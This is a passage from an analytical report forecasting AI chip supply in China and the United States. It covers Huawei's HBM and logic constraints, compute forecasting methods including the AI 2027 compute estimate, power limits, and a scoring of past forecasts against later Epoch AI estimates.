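Huawei could raise its compute per GB of memory by putting more logic on each chip, but this would use more of SMIC's wafers. In Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, says that computing chips may still be scarce after mid-2028, when supply and demand for AI memory may be broadly balanced. SMIC sells logic wafers, so Zhao benefits if customers expect a shortage.

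### How China could do better

China could make more HBM than Epoch assumes if CXMT devoted a larger share of its DRAM wafers to it. Epoch's forecast already uses a total of 500,000 DRAM wafers a month by 2028, which is also what Morgan Stanley estimates CXMT could process, according to the Korea Times. The forecast assigns 20% of these, or 100,000, to HBM. Using 40% would roughly double Huawei's 2028 output, to 2% of Nvidia's. But CXMT's profit was 46% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and it would lose money by switching wafers to a product that mostly fails, so it would probably do this only if Beijing insisted or yields improved.

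Using memory other than HBM would probably help sooner. Epoch's 2028 forecast leaves out chips like the 950PR, which don't use HBM. If Huawei kept making 750,000 of them a year, they would add about 380,000 H100e to the forecast, or nearly 40%. Replacing them with the 960PR, a faster chip planned for 2027, would raise that to about 750,000 H100e if it also avoids HBM. Epoch sees no sign in Huawei's roadmap that later Ascends will use slower memory, but it thinks a severe shortage could change the plan. Nvidia is cutting the memory specifications of its next flagship chip.

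Other Chinese companies would add to Huawei's total. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026* reports that the company's target is several times its 2025 sales, and Global Times reports that another designer, MetaX, began mass-producing a chip made entirely in China in May. But these companies compete with Huawei for the same wafers and memory. Under Epoch's assumptions, the Chinese HBM left for all of them in 2026 would be enough for only about 70,000 chips with as much memory as the 950DT, so Cambricon would need foreign or slower memory to come close to its target. If they used their share of HBM as efficiently as Huawei in 2028, China's total from domestic HBM would be about 1.5 million H100e instead of 1 million.

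China could also expand its logic production faster than expected. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, and cite reports that factories they believe Huawei owns could produce more than SMIC in 2026. ASML's older NXT:1980 machines, which some Chinese factories can still buy, can make 7-nanometre chips. China's own lithography is less advanced. Global Times reports that Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment has shown a model of a new machine and claims that multiple units have processed more than 10 million wafers in total. But the new machine is dry, and 7-nanometre production relies on immersion machines, which print finer detail by putting water between the lens and the wafer. Epoch doubts that China will have its own advanced machines before 2030. Extra logic capacity would add little to Huawei's total AI chip production while memory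 remains the limit.

In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack dies. Its method, LogicFolding, bonds two layers of logic so that a chip holds more transistors without a better manufacturing process. Huawei reports that a partly folded smartphone chip in 2026 has 54% more transistors per square millimetre, and it aims to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. Epoch thinks China is fairly well placed to try. Chinese companies have decades of experience in packaging, the memory maker YMTC already bonds wafers this way, and export controls don't cover most of the tools. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter.

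Huawei also wants to use this kind of bonding for memory. *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* describes a Huawei design, listed in the programme of a 2027 chip conference, that joins five whole wafers to a control chip. Because the wafers are bonded whole, bad dies can't be removed before stacking. If 90% of the dies on each wafer worked, only 59% of five-layer stacks would work, and at 80% a third would.

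The same problem is worse for logic. Two Kirin-sized dies that each yield 70% would make a working pair about half the time, but two 800 mm² dies would do so less than 2% of the time, before counting bonding failures. Two layers also use twice as much silicon, so folding gives Huawei a stronger chip and more compute per GB of memory, but not much more compute per logic wafer. Huawei doesn't plan to use folding in an Ascend chip until 2030, two years after Nvidia's Feynman chips are due to stack logic made on a much denser process.

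## Forecasting US and global AI chip supply

American chipmakers, like Huawei, need logic dies, HBM and packaging. Forecasters know much more about the American side because Nvidia and its suppliers report sales and plans every quarter. Forecasters usually forecast the world total first and then estimate the American share.

### From suppliers' capacity to chips

Nvidia's formal revenue guidance reaches only one quarter ahead, so longer forecasts start from what its suppliers can make. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) finds that packaging was the scarcest part in late 2024 and early 2025, when Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together took nearly all of TSMC's output of CoWoS, the packaging process that leading AI chips use. TSMC expanded CoWoS capacity during 2025, and memory became the limit. The same four companies used nearly all the world's high-bandwidth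 memory (HBM) in the second half of that year.

All three large HBM makers are effectively sold out, and Epoch AI reports that the shortage should last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. Sold-out production makes HBM output easier to forecast, because it depends more on factories that already exist or are under construction and less on changes in demand. The number of AI chips also depends on how much HBM each one uses. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 GB, about twice as much as the H200, so the same HBM supply is enough for about half as many B300s.

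Logic wafers limited supply less. The four designers used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge capacity in 2024 and 2025, and could get more by outbidding phone and computer makers. That will get harder as Nvidia's Rubin generation moves to TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Europe 2031 forecasts that a shortage of the most advanced lithography machines will slow the growth of world AI compute from about 2.2 times a year now to 1.25 times a year by 2031.

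Nvidia supplies over 60% of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's count, and most of the rest comes from chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Supply of these chips can grow at a very different pace from Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100e. That was twice the compute shipped in the previous quarter, with only 65% more chips. It was also about a third of Nvidia's average quarterly output for 2026, based on Epoch's estimate of 23 million H100e for the year. A forecast that multiplies Nvidia's sales by a fixed factor would miss a jump like this.

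### From company spending to chips

The other common method starts with the buyers:

H100e bought = capital spending × share spent on AI servers / cost per H100e

Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), written for the scenario *AI 2027*, converts spending into chips company by company. Microsoft had announced $80 billion of spending for 2025. Dean assumed that 70% would go to AI servers, at about $23,000 per H100e, which gives 2.4 million H100e. The 70% was a judgement. The share had been 55% the year before, and at that share the same budget would buy 1.9 million.

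Forecasts can use growth rates instead of company details. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You notes that the largest cloud companies raised capital spending by about 70% in 2025 and that AI chips get about 30% more cost-effective each year. Multiplying the two gives growth of 2.2 times in the compute these companies buy, but he estimates that new installed compute grew 2.7 times in 2025. A rising share of capital spending on servers, which Dean had expected, and purchases by buyers outside this group could each explain part of the difference.

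Spending can't grow at this rate for long. AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, about 3% of US GDP, and two more years of 70% growth would take it to nearly $3 trillion. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 projection that spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that they would have to borrow or draw on savings. A later Epoch study of the AI company Anthropic concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

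### The compute forecast in *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, in April 2025. Its compute forecast doesn't depend on the rest of the story, so readers can judge it separately. In it, Dean estimated the world's stock of AI chips at 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024 and expected it to reach 100 million by December 2027.

Dean got the growth rate by multiplying two factors. He expected the arithmetic a chip can do per unit of silicon to grow 1.35 times a year, continuing a historical trend, and the area of silicon in finished AI chips to grow 1.65 times a year, limited by packaging and HBM. TSMC and SK Hynix were projecting annual growth of about 1.6 times in packaging capacity and HBM demand. Dean expected both to double each year, then divided by 1.2 because the newer processes are harder to run, which gives about 1.65. The product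 of the two factors is about 2.2, and he used 2.25.

At a constant growth rate of 2.25 times a year, 8.5 million becomes 19 million at the end of 2025, 43 million at the end of 2026 and 97 million at the end of 2027. His own table gives slightly lower figures for 2025 and 2026, 18 and 40 million, which are fairer to score. The next table compares his figures with totals based on Epoch's sales estimates. The 2024 total follows from Epoch's statement that the stock tripled in 2025. The mid-2026 total applies the 2.6-fold annual growth reported by iXBT to about 12 million H100e sold by mid-2025.

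| Date | Dean (million H100e) | Based on Epoch (million H100e) | Dean's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 27% high |
| End of 2025 | 18 | 20 | 10% low |
| Mid-2026 | 27 (interpolated) | 31 | 14% low |
| End of 2026 | 40 | about 50 (extrapolated) | about 20% low |

The last figure assumes that sales keep growing about 2.5 times a year, the rate Epoch AI finds since 2024. Adding Nvidia's 23 million H100e for 2026 to the 20 million sold earlier would exceed Dean's 40 million, even without any chips from Google, Amazon or AMD. The estimate could be too high, because Nvidia hadn't booked any Rubin sales by the end of July. If the stock does reach about 50 million, it would only need to double in 2027 to reach Dean's 100 million.

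Dean's forecast for the end of 2025 was close partly because he overestimated the starting stock of compute and underestimated its growth, and these errors offset each other. His estimate of 5 million H100e produced in 2024 agrees with Epoch AI's data, so the excess in his starting stock comes from earlier years. He assumed that 2 million H100e existed before 2023, while Epoch counts about 280,000 sold in 2022 and nothing earlier. For 2023, Dean and Epoch nearly agree on Nvidia, at 1.2 million and 1.1 million. Dean added another 800,000, mostly for Google, whose TPUs come to only about 190,000 H100e in Epoch's data. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from differences in coverage, and some of the older chips Dean counted may well exist.

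Production is a better test of the forecast than total stock because it excludes chips that already existed. Dean forecast production of 11 million H100e for 2025, about 17% below the roughly 13 million that Epoch's totals imply. He was forecasting only nine months ahead, and the largest buyers had already announced their budgets.

The accuracy of Dean's forecast of 18 million also depends on which count it is compared with. It would look too high against Epoch AI's January 2026 total of just over 15 million, but that total probably ran only to about September 2025, since Epoch now puts sales up to then at 16 million. It would also look too high against the number of chips running at the end of 2025, which Epoch estimates at 16 million if chips take three months to go from sale to use, and 12 million if they take six. Dean worked from shipments, so the 20 million sold is the most comparable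 count.

Dean was right that memory and packaging, rather than wafers, would limit chip production in 2025. He underestimated Rubin, Nvidia's next chip. He assumed it would equal 6 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, but Nvidia's published 8-bit speed makes it equal to 8.8. This underestimate will matter mainly in 2027.

His figures for individual companies were less reliable than the total. For the leading AI company, which he modelled on OpenAI, he forecast about 1.6 million H100e around the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates 1.7 million for OpenAI. His forecasts imply 4 million for Google and 2.7 million for Meta, while Epoch estimates 5 million and 2.3 million. For xAI, he forecast 1.5 million because he relied on the company's announcement that it would spend about $30 billion on AI servers in 2025. Epoch estimates that xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. Errors in both directions partly cancel in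 a world total, but they still affect a forecast of which laboratory will have the most compute.

### Other forecasts of spending and output

Companies' own budgets have been too low. The 2025 plans Dean collected from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta total $320 billion, 42% more than the $226 billion they spent in 2024. At the 70% growth that Epoch AI reports, they would have spent about $385 billion. Plans were again too low in 2026. Alphabet raised its plan for the year in July from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion, according to GSFM's *AI Data Center Compute Capacity, U.S. Versus The Rest Of The World* (2026).

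Trend forecasts of capital spending have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the large cloud companies' spending has quadrupled since GPT-4's release in March 2023, in line with Epoch's earlier projection, though Epoch was evaluating its own forecast.

The IFP and CFR scenarios for chip sales to China also relied on forecasts of American output. IFP's forecast of 6.89 million B300e for 2026 is about 17 million H100e, while Epoch now expects 23 million from Nvidia alone. CFR estimated that 3 million H200s would be about 9% of Nvidia's output, which implies a total of about 33 million H100e. CFR may have measured the newer chips by their 4-bit speed, which would raise its total for Nvidia and explain some of the excess over Epoch's figure.

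The table collects these scores. The later figures are themselves estimates or revised plans, and 2026 isn't over.

| Forecast | Made | Forecast value | Later figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies' plans for 2025 | Early 2025 | $320 billion | about $385 billion | 17% low |
| Dean, compute produced in 2025 | April 2025 | 11 million H100e | about 13 million | 17% low |
| Dean, world spending on AI data centres in 2026 | April 2025 | $600 billion | almost $1 trillion | about 40% low |
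| IFP, American output in 2026 | October 2025 | 17 million H100e | over 23 million | at least 25% low |
| CFR, Nvidia's output in 2026 | December 2025 | 33 million H100e | 23 million | about 45% high |
| Alphabet's plan for 2026 | Before July 2026 | $180–190 billion | $195–205 billion | about 8% low |

Most of these forecasts were too low, and the spending forecast made furthest ahead was one of the worst. But all of them date from a boom, and a forecaster who raised new forecasts to correct for this would overshoot when growth slows. Nvidia's data-centre revenue shows how large the errors can be in both directions. According to Epoch AI, it was $15.0 billion in the year to January 2023, $47.5 billion the next year and $115.3 billion the year after. Assuming 70% growth in early 2023, about the rate at which Nvidia's AI sales later settled, would have led to a forecast of $26 billion for the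 following year, little more than half the actual figure. Assuming that year's growth would repeat would have led to a forecast of $150 billion for the next, 30% too high.

Compute growth is slowing in the same way. New computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since, according to Epoch AI. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Rubin. In May 2026 Epoch AI expected the world's stock to grow about threefold again this year, with a range of two- to threefold. Growth in the year to June was 2.6-fold, so the upper part of that range now looks unlikely.

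### From a world total to an American one

Analysts get an American figure by multiplying the world total by the share that is in the United States or belongs to American companies. Epoch AI estimates from customs records and domestic production data that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes. For a world total of 20 million H100e, that gives 14.4 million in the United States and 2 million in China, a ratio of 7.2. The five largest American owners hold almost the same share, 71%, though that figure covers a different set of chips.

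*The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, puts almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in the United States as of May 2025. GSFM, an investment firm, puts the American share at 93%, which can't be right if China has 10%. The figure may come from a list of known large sites, which would favour the United States. Epoch's list of AI data centres covers only about 44% of the world's compute.

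With 93% of the world total, the United States would have 18.6 million H100e, and the extra 4.2 million would be twice China's whole stock. The US total differs by only 7% between the more credible shares of 70% and 75%. The error in the world total is probably larger, since Epoch AI's 90% intervals for most of its individual chip estimates span about a factor of two.

### Electric power and construction

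A chip does no work until a data centre has the power to run it. The loss from waiting depends on how fast the stock is growing:

working compute = compute sold × (annual growth)^(−delay in years)

With threefold annual growth, a three-month delay leaves 76% of the chips sold so far in operation and a six-month delay leaves 58%, close to Epoch's 16 and 12 million out of 20 million. A one-year delay would leave a third. If American data centres fell a year behind while Chinese ones kept pace with deliveries, the US-to-China ratio of 7.2 would fall to 2.4 when counting only working compute. This is the strongest argument that power could decide the gap.

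Forecasters have underestimated how much power AI needs. Dean expected AI data centres to require 15 gigawatts worldwide at the end of 2025, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts their capacity at 29.6. The number of chips doesn't explain the difference, since Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* gives Stanford's count as 17.1 million H100e, slightly below Dean's 18 million. It also puts the power used by the chips alone at 11.8 gigawatts, or about 690 watts per H100e. Dean allowed 750 watts per H100e for everything, including servers, networking and cooling. Stanford's total is two and a half times the chips' power. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by roughly two, which would give about 24 gigawatts.

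Older chips are part of the reason. Google's TPU v5e, sold from 2022, uses about 1,100 watts per H100e before overhead. Newer sites are closer to Dean's assumption. In December 2025, OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, was running about 100,000 GB200 chips on a little over 200 megawatts, or around 900 watts per H100e for the whole installation. Dean's forecast for 2027, when newer chips will dominate, may therefore be more accurate. He expected AI to use 62 gigawatts worldwide, 50 of them in the United States, where he expected total generating capacity to grow by only about 70 gigawatts, to 1,350.

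Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, built a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre and compared ten countries, not including China. They found that speed matters more than electricity prices. A year's delay costs an American site about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value, while a doubling of power prices costs it $441 million. They estimate that an American project takes about 24 months from approval to running its first chips, compared with 22 in the United Arab Emirates and 42 in Germany. The American figure mostly describes places with favourable rules, such as Texas, and leaves out the permits and planning that come before construction. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition are all becoming tighter constraints. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report in *The impending, inescapable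 deluge of artificial intelligence* that local protests over electricity prices and water have also spread.

There is also good evidence that US electricity supply wasn't the main limit up to 2026. OpenAI switched on the first 147 megawatts at Abilene in 13 months. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, said in May 2025 that its hardware took about three months to install, and by the end of the year that had fallen to weeks. If chips had been piling up for lack of power, installation should have taken longer. Epoch AI finds that the record for power at a single data centre has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, and the record for compute every seven. The difference comes from efficiency gains, which raise compute per unit of power by about 40% a year.

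Developers can avoid some grid delays by generating power on site, and the Carnegie model implies that they should be willing to pay at least double the usual price to open a year earlier. Hourly rents for AI chips rose by about 30% in 2026, so working chips are scarce, but a shortage of either power or chips could explain the increase. The memory shortage suggests that chip supply is the cause. However, the installation times are from 2025, and the chips added each quarter now need far more power than they did then. Data centres also usually receive their chips last, so a power shortage could lead developers to postpone chip orders instead of leaving hardware idle.

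China's grid is growing much faster than that of the United States, but this is of limited use until China has more chips. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, a review of public reporting, judges that China is catching up fastest in AI models and electricity and more slowly in advanced chips. China's chips are less efficient, so they need more electricity. Huawei's Horinger site draws about 2,100 watts per H100e, more than twice the figure for Abilene. Even at that rate, all the chips that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026 would need less than 2 gigawatts. If 72% of Nvidia's 2026 output goes to the United States, those chips would need about 14 gigawatts at Abilene's rate.

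The size of the chip gap also limits how much an American power shortage could narrow it. That 72% would be about 16.6 million H100e, roughly 15 times the 1.1 million that Epoch's estimates imply for all Chinese chipmakers. If half of the American chips had no power, the United States would still add over seven times as much working compute as Chinese factories produce. Power would matter far more if the US government let China buy Blackwells in large numbers, because China could build data centres for them quickly while American buyers waited for grid connections.

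Construction plans are also easier to track in the United States than in China. Federal Reserve (2026) staff left China out of their chart of planned AI clusters up to 2030 because they had too little information about its projects. They treated even their figures for existing Chinese systems as lower bounds. A forecast based on announced sites would therefore include planned American projects, some of which may never open, but miss much of what China plans to build.

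Delays to data centres in the United States could also send chips abroad instead of leaving them idle. In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay drops the United States from second place to fifth for returns on a new data centre, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. American companies might then build more abroad. The share of chips located in the United States would fall while the share owned by American companies stayed the same, and a forecast based on customs records would show the gap narrowing even if Chinese companies had gained no chips.

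## How past forecasts of Chinese chip supply turned out

Forecasts of AI chip supply for 2025 and 2026 were mostly too low for both the United States and China, but they missed by a wider margin for China. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The market research firm IDC later counted 812,000, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026). Some forecasters who underestimated Huawei's output still got its gap with Nvidia about right, because the gap is so wide that doubling Huawei's output barely changes it.

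The table scores the main forecasts. The later figures are also estimates, and those for 2026 cover a year that hasn't ended.

| Date | Forecaster | Quantity | Forecast | Later estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | US Commerce Department | Huawei's AI chips, 2025 | at most 200,000 | 800,000–812,000 | at least 75% low |
| September 2025 | Patel and colleagues | Huawei's AI chips, 2025 | 805,000 | 800,000–812,000 | within 1% |
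| December 2025 | CFR, median case | Huawei's AI chips, 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000–812,000 | about 50% low |
| Autumn 2025 | Bloomberg's sources | Huawei's 910Cs, 2025 | about 300,000 | 600,000–653,000 | 50% low or more |
| September 2025 | Patel and colleagues | Huawei's AI chips, 2026 | 250,000–300,000 | 1.5 million | at least 80% low |
| October 2025 | Forecasts cited by IFP | Huawei's compute, 2026 | 62,000–160,000 B300e | 350,000 B300e | 54–82% low |
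| December 2025 | CFR, median and high cases | Huawei's AI chips, 2026 | 1 million and 2 million | 1.5 million | 33% low and 33% high |
| December 2025 | CFR, high case | Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's, 2026 | 4% | just under 4% | about right |
| December 2025 | TrendForce | Chinese makers' share of China's high-end market, 2026 | about 50% | nearly 90% (its own later forecast) | far too low |
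| | Bernstein | Nvidia's share of China's market, 2025 | 40% | 55% of cards | depends on the measure |
| 2015 | Chinese government | Chip self-sufficiency, 2025 (a goal) | 70% | about 23% in 2023 | far too high |

### Huawei's output in 2025

Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department gave the 200,000 figure to a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee on 12 June 2025, at a hearing on his bureau's budget (Nimitz Tech, 2025). He put Huawei's Ascend production capacity for the year "at or below 200,000", so 200,000 was an upper limit (*Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*). Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reports that he was responding to lawmakers who worried that China was gaining ground. He agreed that China was "catching up quickly", so he doesn't seem to have been playing down the threat.

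Three months later Patel and colleagues called the 200,000 "significantly off the mark". They estimated that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascends in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. IDC's later count of Ascends is less than 1% higher. It is a better test of their estimate than Epoch AI's 800,000, because Epoch mostly followed SemiAnalysis, the firm behind the 805,000. Only Cambricon's accounts allow a check on IDC's counts, which look sound there. IDC gives Cambricon about 116,000 cards, and the company reported selling 117,436 chips of all kinds. But IDC could have taken its figure from those accounts, so the match is weaker evidence for its count for Huawei, which publishes nothing similar.

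Kessler may have left out chips with TSMC dies, which could justify a figure far below 800,000. According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei obtained enough logic dies from TSMC, in breach of export controls, for every Ascend chip it shipped in 2024 and 2025.

However, 200,000 doesn't fit the narrower definitions well either. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, so a limit based only on Chinese-made logic dies should have been much higher. If the memory also had to be made in China, the total would be close to zero, because CXMT had barely started making HBM. Kessler spoke only of Ascend capacity.

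The CFR paper probably combines figures for two different years. It attributes to SemiAnalysis an estimate that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips. Patel and colleagues give very similar numbers, but they forecast 250,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2026, and their 1.5 million is the number of chips that SMIC's dies could have gone into in 2025. CFR may instead have used other figures that SemiAnalysis published elsewhere.

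This made the low estimates look better supported than they were. CFR described 800,000 chips as double the highest public estimate, but SemiAnalysis had published an estimate of 805,000 three months earlier.

That autumn, Gulf News carried a Bloomberg report that Huawei would make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 level. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire, who later wrote the CFR paper, inferred that Huawei was making 300,000 chips in 2025 and said that this validated the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000. But 300,000 is 50% above what Kessler had called a ceiling, and it covers only the 910C.

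### Dies, packages and models

Huawei's reported plan for 2026 can be counted in chips or in dies, so analysts can easily misread one another's figures. RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* gives 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million dies across all models. Each 910C uses two dies, so the 910Cs account for 1.2 million, leaving up to 400,000 for other models. A reader who mistook the 1.6 million dies for finished 910Cs would overstate Huawei's planned 910C output almost threefold.

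The die figures also don't measure a single year's production. According to IEEE ComSoc, they include dies that Huawei already had in inventory, as well as its estimates of how many would fail. Some of the dies for 2026 could therefore have been made in 2024.

American companies create the same confusion. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia announced its Rubin rack as the NVL144, counting dies, then renamed the same hardware the NVL72 in 2026, counting packages. Comparing Nvidia's 144 dies with the 384 packages in Huawei's CloudMatrix would make Huawei's system look only 2.7 times as large, when it has 5.3 times as many packages.

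Production and shipments can also differ, especially when a company has plenty of one part and too little of another. Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC makes logic dies for almost 1.5 million chips in 2025, while Huawei ships 805,000 because it lacks the memory to finish the rest. An analyst could report either number as Huawei's 2025 production, depending on the stage they count.

Even two counts of finished chips can differ if they include different models. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* forecasts that Chinese vendors will ship 2.123 million high-end AI chips for cloud computing in 2026, 136% more than the year before, which implies about 900,000 in 2025. IDC counted 1.65 million Chinese cards in 2025, nearly twice as many, because it included smaller or weaker models that DIGITIMES presumably left out. Applying DIGITIMES's growth rate to IDC's total would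 give a forecast of 3.9 million Chinese chips in 2026 instead of 2.1 million.

### CFR's projection of December 2025

McGuire's projection for CFR multiplied the number of chips that Huawei and Nvidia would make by each chip's total processing performance. His median case for Huawei used the top of what he believed to be the public range, and his high case doubled that figure. For Nvidia, he started from Jensen Huang's statement that the company would make four to five million chips in 2025. He assumed that output would grow 50% in each of the next two years, and that each year's new chip would account for 20% of output in its first year and 80% in its second.

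The table compares his figures with later estimates by Epoch AI. The median share for 2026 is half the high case, and the later share for 2025 is a rough calculation.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's chips, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei's chips, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Huawei's chips, later estimate | 800,000 | 1.5 million | |
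| Nvidia's chips, CFR | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Nvidia's chips, later estimate | 4.5 million | 5.9 million | |
| Huawei's share of Nvidia's compute, median case | under 3% | about 2% | 1% |
| Huawei's share of Nvidia's compute, high case | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| Huawei's share of Nvidia's compute, later estimate | about 6% | just under 4% | |

CFR called the high case "very aggressive", but within months 800,000 was the standard count for 2025. The paper's main conclusion, that Huawei produces at most about 5% of Nvidia's compute, still held because McGuire had also calculated it for the high case. If he had published only the median case, his estimate of Huawei's share for 2025 would have been less than half the later estimate.

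The gap was also so large that doubling Huawei's share from 2.5% to 5% would still leave it far behind. McGuire wrote that even a hundredfold increase in the number of Huawei's chips by 2027 would leave it with less than half of Nvidia's compute. On his assumptions, this holds even if Huawei starts from 800,000 chips. Eighty million Ascend 950s would equal about 40 million H100e, and his figures imply about 100 million for Nvidia.

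For 2026, overestimates of Chinese and American supply largely cancelled out in the ratio between them. The high case has a million 910Cs and a million 950s, or about 1.3 million H100e, which is nearly 50% above Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000. The 33 million H100e that CFR implied for Nvidia is about 45% above Epoch's 23 million. Dividing the Chinese figure by the Nvidia figure gives 4%, almost exactly the ratio between Epoch's later estimates.

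Most of the excess on Nvidia's side comes from the number format. McGuire's chip counts and product mix give only about 25 million H100e when converted at 8-bit speeds. He seems to have rated the newest chips by their 4-bit speed, though he says he leaves out the benefits of low precision. The fivefold lead he gives Nvidia's best chip also suggests this. It is close to the ratio between the B300 and the 910C when the B300 is rated at 4 bits, and well above the 16-bit ratio of a little over three. With all chips measured at 8 bits, his two cases put Huawei's share at about 2.5% and 5%, and Epoch's figure of just under 4% lies between them.

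McGuire's forecast of Nvidia's chip output became slightly less accurate between the ChinaTalk interview and the paper, which came out about ten weeks later. In the interview, he assumed that output would grow by 25% a year, which gives 5.6 million chips in 2026, within 5% of Epoch's estimate. In the paper, he assumed 50%, which gives a figure 14% too high. He considered 50% conservative because Nvidia had just doubled its output.

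Other parts of the paper have also held up. McGuire noticed that the Ascend 950 would be slower than the 910C and suggested that most 910s might contain TSMC dies, because SMIC was struggling to make large ones. A teardown of the 910C found TSMC dies, which fits his suggestion. Epoch AI has since attributed the 950's smaller dies to poor yields. CFR predicted that counting other chipmakers would widen the American lead. Epoch's data supports this, since other Chinese chipmakers add about a quarter to Huawei's output, while other American ones may add as much as two thirds to Nvidia's.

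The undercount still matters for questions other than the ratio to Nvidia, such as how many large models Chinese laboratories could train. With 400,000 910Cs, Huawei would have supplied about 320,000 H100e in 2025, while Epoch estimates 530,000. The difference is roughly the compute of xAI's Colossus data centre.

### IFP's range and Epoch's estimate in one unit

IFP gives its 2026 range for Huawei in B300e, while Epoch AI uses H100e, so the estimates look further apart than they are. The next table gives the main 2026 estimates in both units, at 2.5 H100e per B300. It also splits Epoch's total by the origin of the memory, which explains most of the difference.

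| Estimate for 2026 | Published | H100e | B300e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, Huawei | September 2025 | 200,000–240,000 | 80,000–95,000 |
| Forecasts cited by IFP, Huawei | October 2025 | 155,000–400,000 | 62,000–160,000 |
| IFP's model, all Chinese makers | October 2025 | 420,000 | 167,000 |
| IFP, China's domestic output | March 2026 | about 250,000 | about 100,000 |
| Epoch AI, Huawei chips with Chinese HBM | September 2026 | 120,000 | 48,000 |
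| Epoch AI, Huawei chips with Chinese memory of any kind | September 2026 | 500,000 | 200,000 |
| Epoch AI, all Huawei chips | September 2026 | 880,000 | 350,000 |

Epoch's total is more than twice the top of IFP's range and almost six times the bottom, but its figure for chips with Chinese HBM is below the bottom. The earlier forecasts for Chinese HBM were therefore not too low, and may have been too high. Huawei exceeded the forecasts because it also used two other kinds of memory. Epoch estimates that chips with stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM account for about 380,000 H100e, and that the 950PR, which uses slower memory, accounts for about the same amount.

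The source of the 950PR's memory is uncertain. If it came from abroad, the figure in the row for Chinese memory of any kind would fall towards 120,000 H100e, while the total would stay the same.

IFP's later forecast was further from Epoch's estimate than its earlier one. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated in March that a million H200s would be about four times what China could make that year, which implies roughly 250,000 H100 equivalents. That is 40% lower than IFP's figure from the previous October. IFP may have meant only chips without foreign parts, since it wrote of what China could manufacture domestically. In that case, the comparable figure from Epoch is 120,000 or 500,000, depending on whether chips with slower memory count, and IFP's figure is between the two.

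IFP overstated the American lead in newly made compute, but by much less than it understated China's output, because it underestimated American output too. Nvidia alone now seems likely to exceed the total that IFP expected from all American companies. IFP's October model put the lead at 31 to 1, assuming no exports or smuggling. The same formula gives between 16 to 1 and 26 to 1 with about 1.1 million H100e for all Chinese makers and 23 to 38 million for American ones. The American range depends on how much Google, Amazon and others add to Nvidia's figure.

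### Why a market share can rise while supply stays short

TrendForce forecast in December 2025 that China's market for high-end AI chips would grow by more than 60% in 2026 and that Chinese suppliers would take about half of it, according to Tom's Hardware. It later raised its forecast of their share to nearly 90%. Beijing's refusal to admit most H200s can explain much of this change, even if Chinese factories make no more chips than TrendForce had expected.

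The formula is

domestic share = Chinese-made chips sold / (Chinese-made chips sold + imported chips sold)

According to IDC data reported by Khaleej Times, Chinese vendors shipped 1.65 million cards in 2025, a 41% share, while Nvidia shipped 2.2 million and AMD 160,000. If Nvidia had shipped none and the others had shipped the same number, the Chinese share would have been 91%, but Chinese companies would have received 55% fewer cards.

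A share of sales leaves out the chips that buyers wanted and couldn't get, so China's domestic share can rise while its shortage worsens. TrendForce forecasts a higher domestic share, but its *2026 China AI Chip Industry* describes China's access to advanced chipmaking, HBM and packaging as severely constrained, and concludes that the gap between supply and demand for compute is still widening. The price of an H200 server in mainland China tripled during 2026, as one would expect if imports fell faster than domestic output could replace them.

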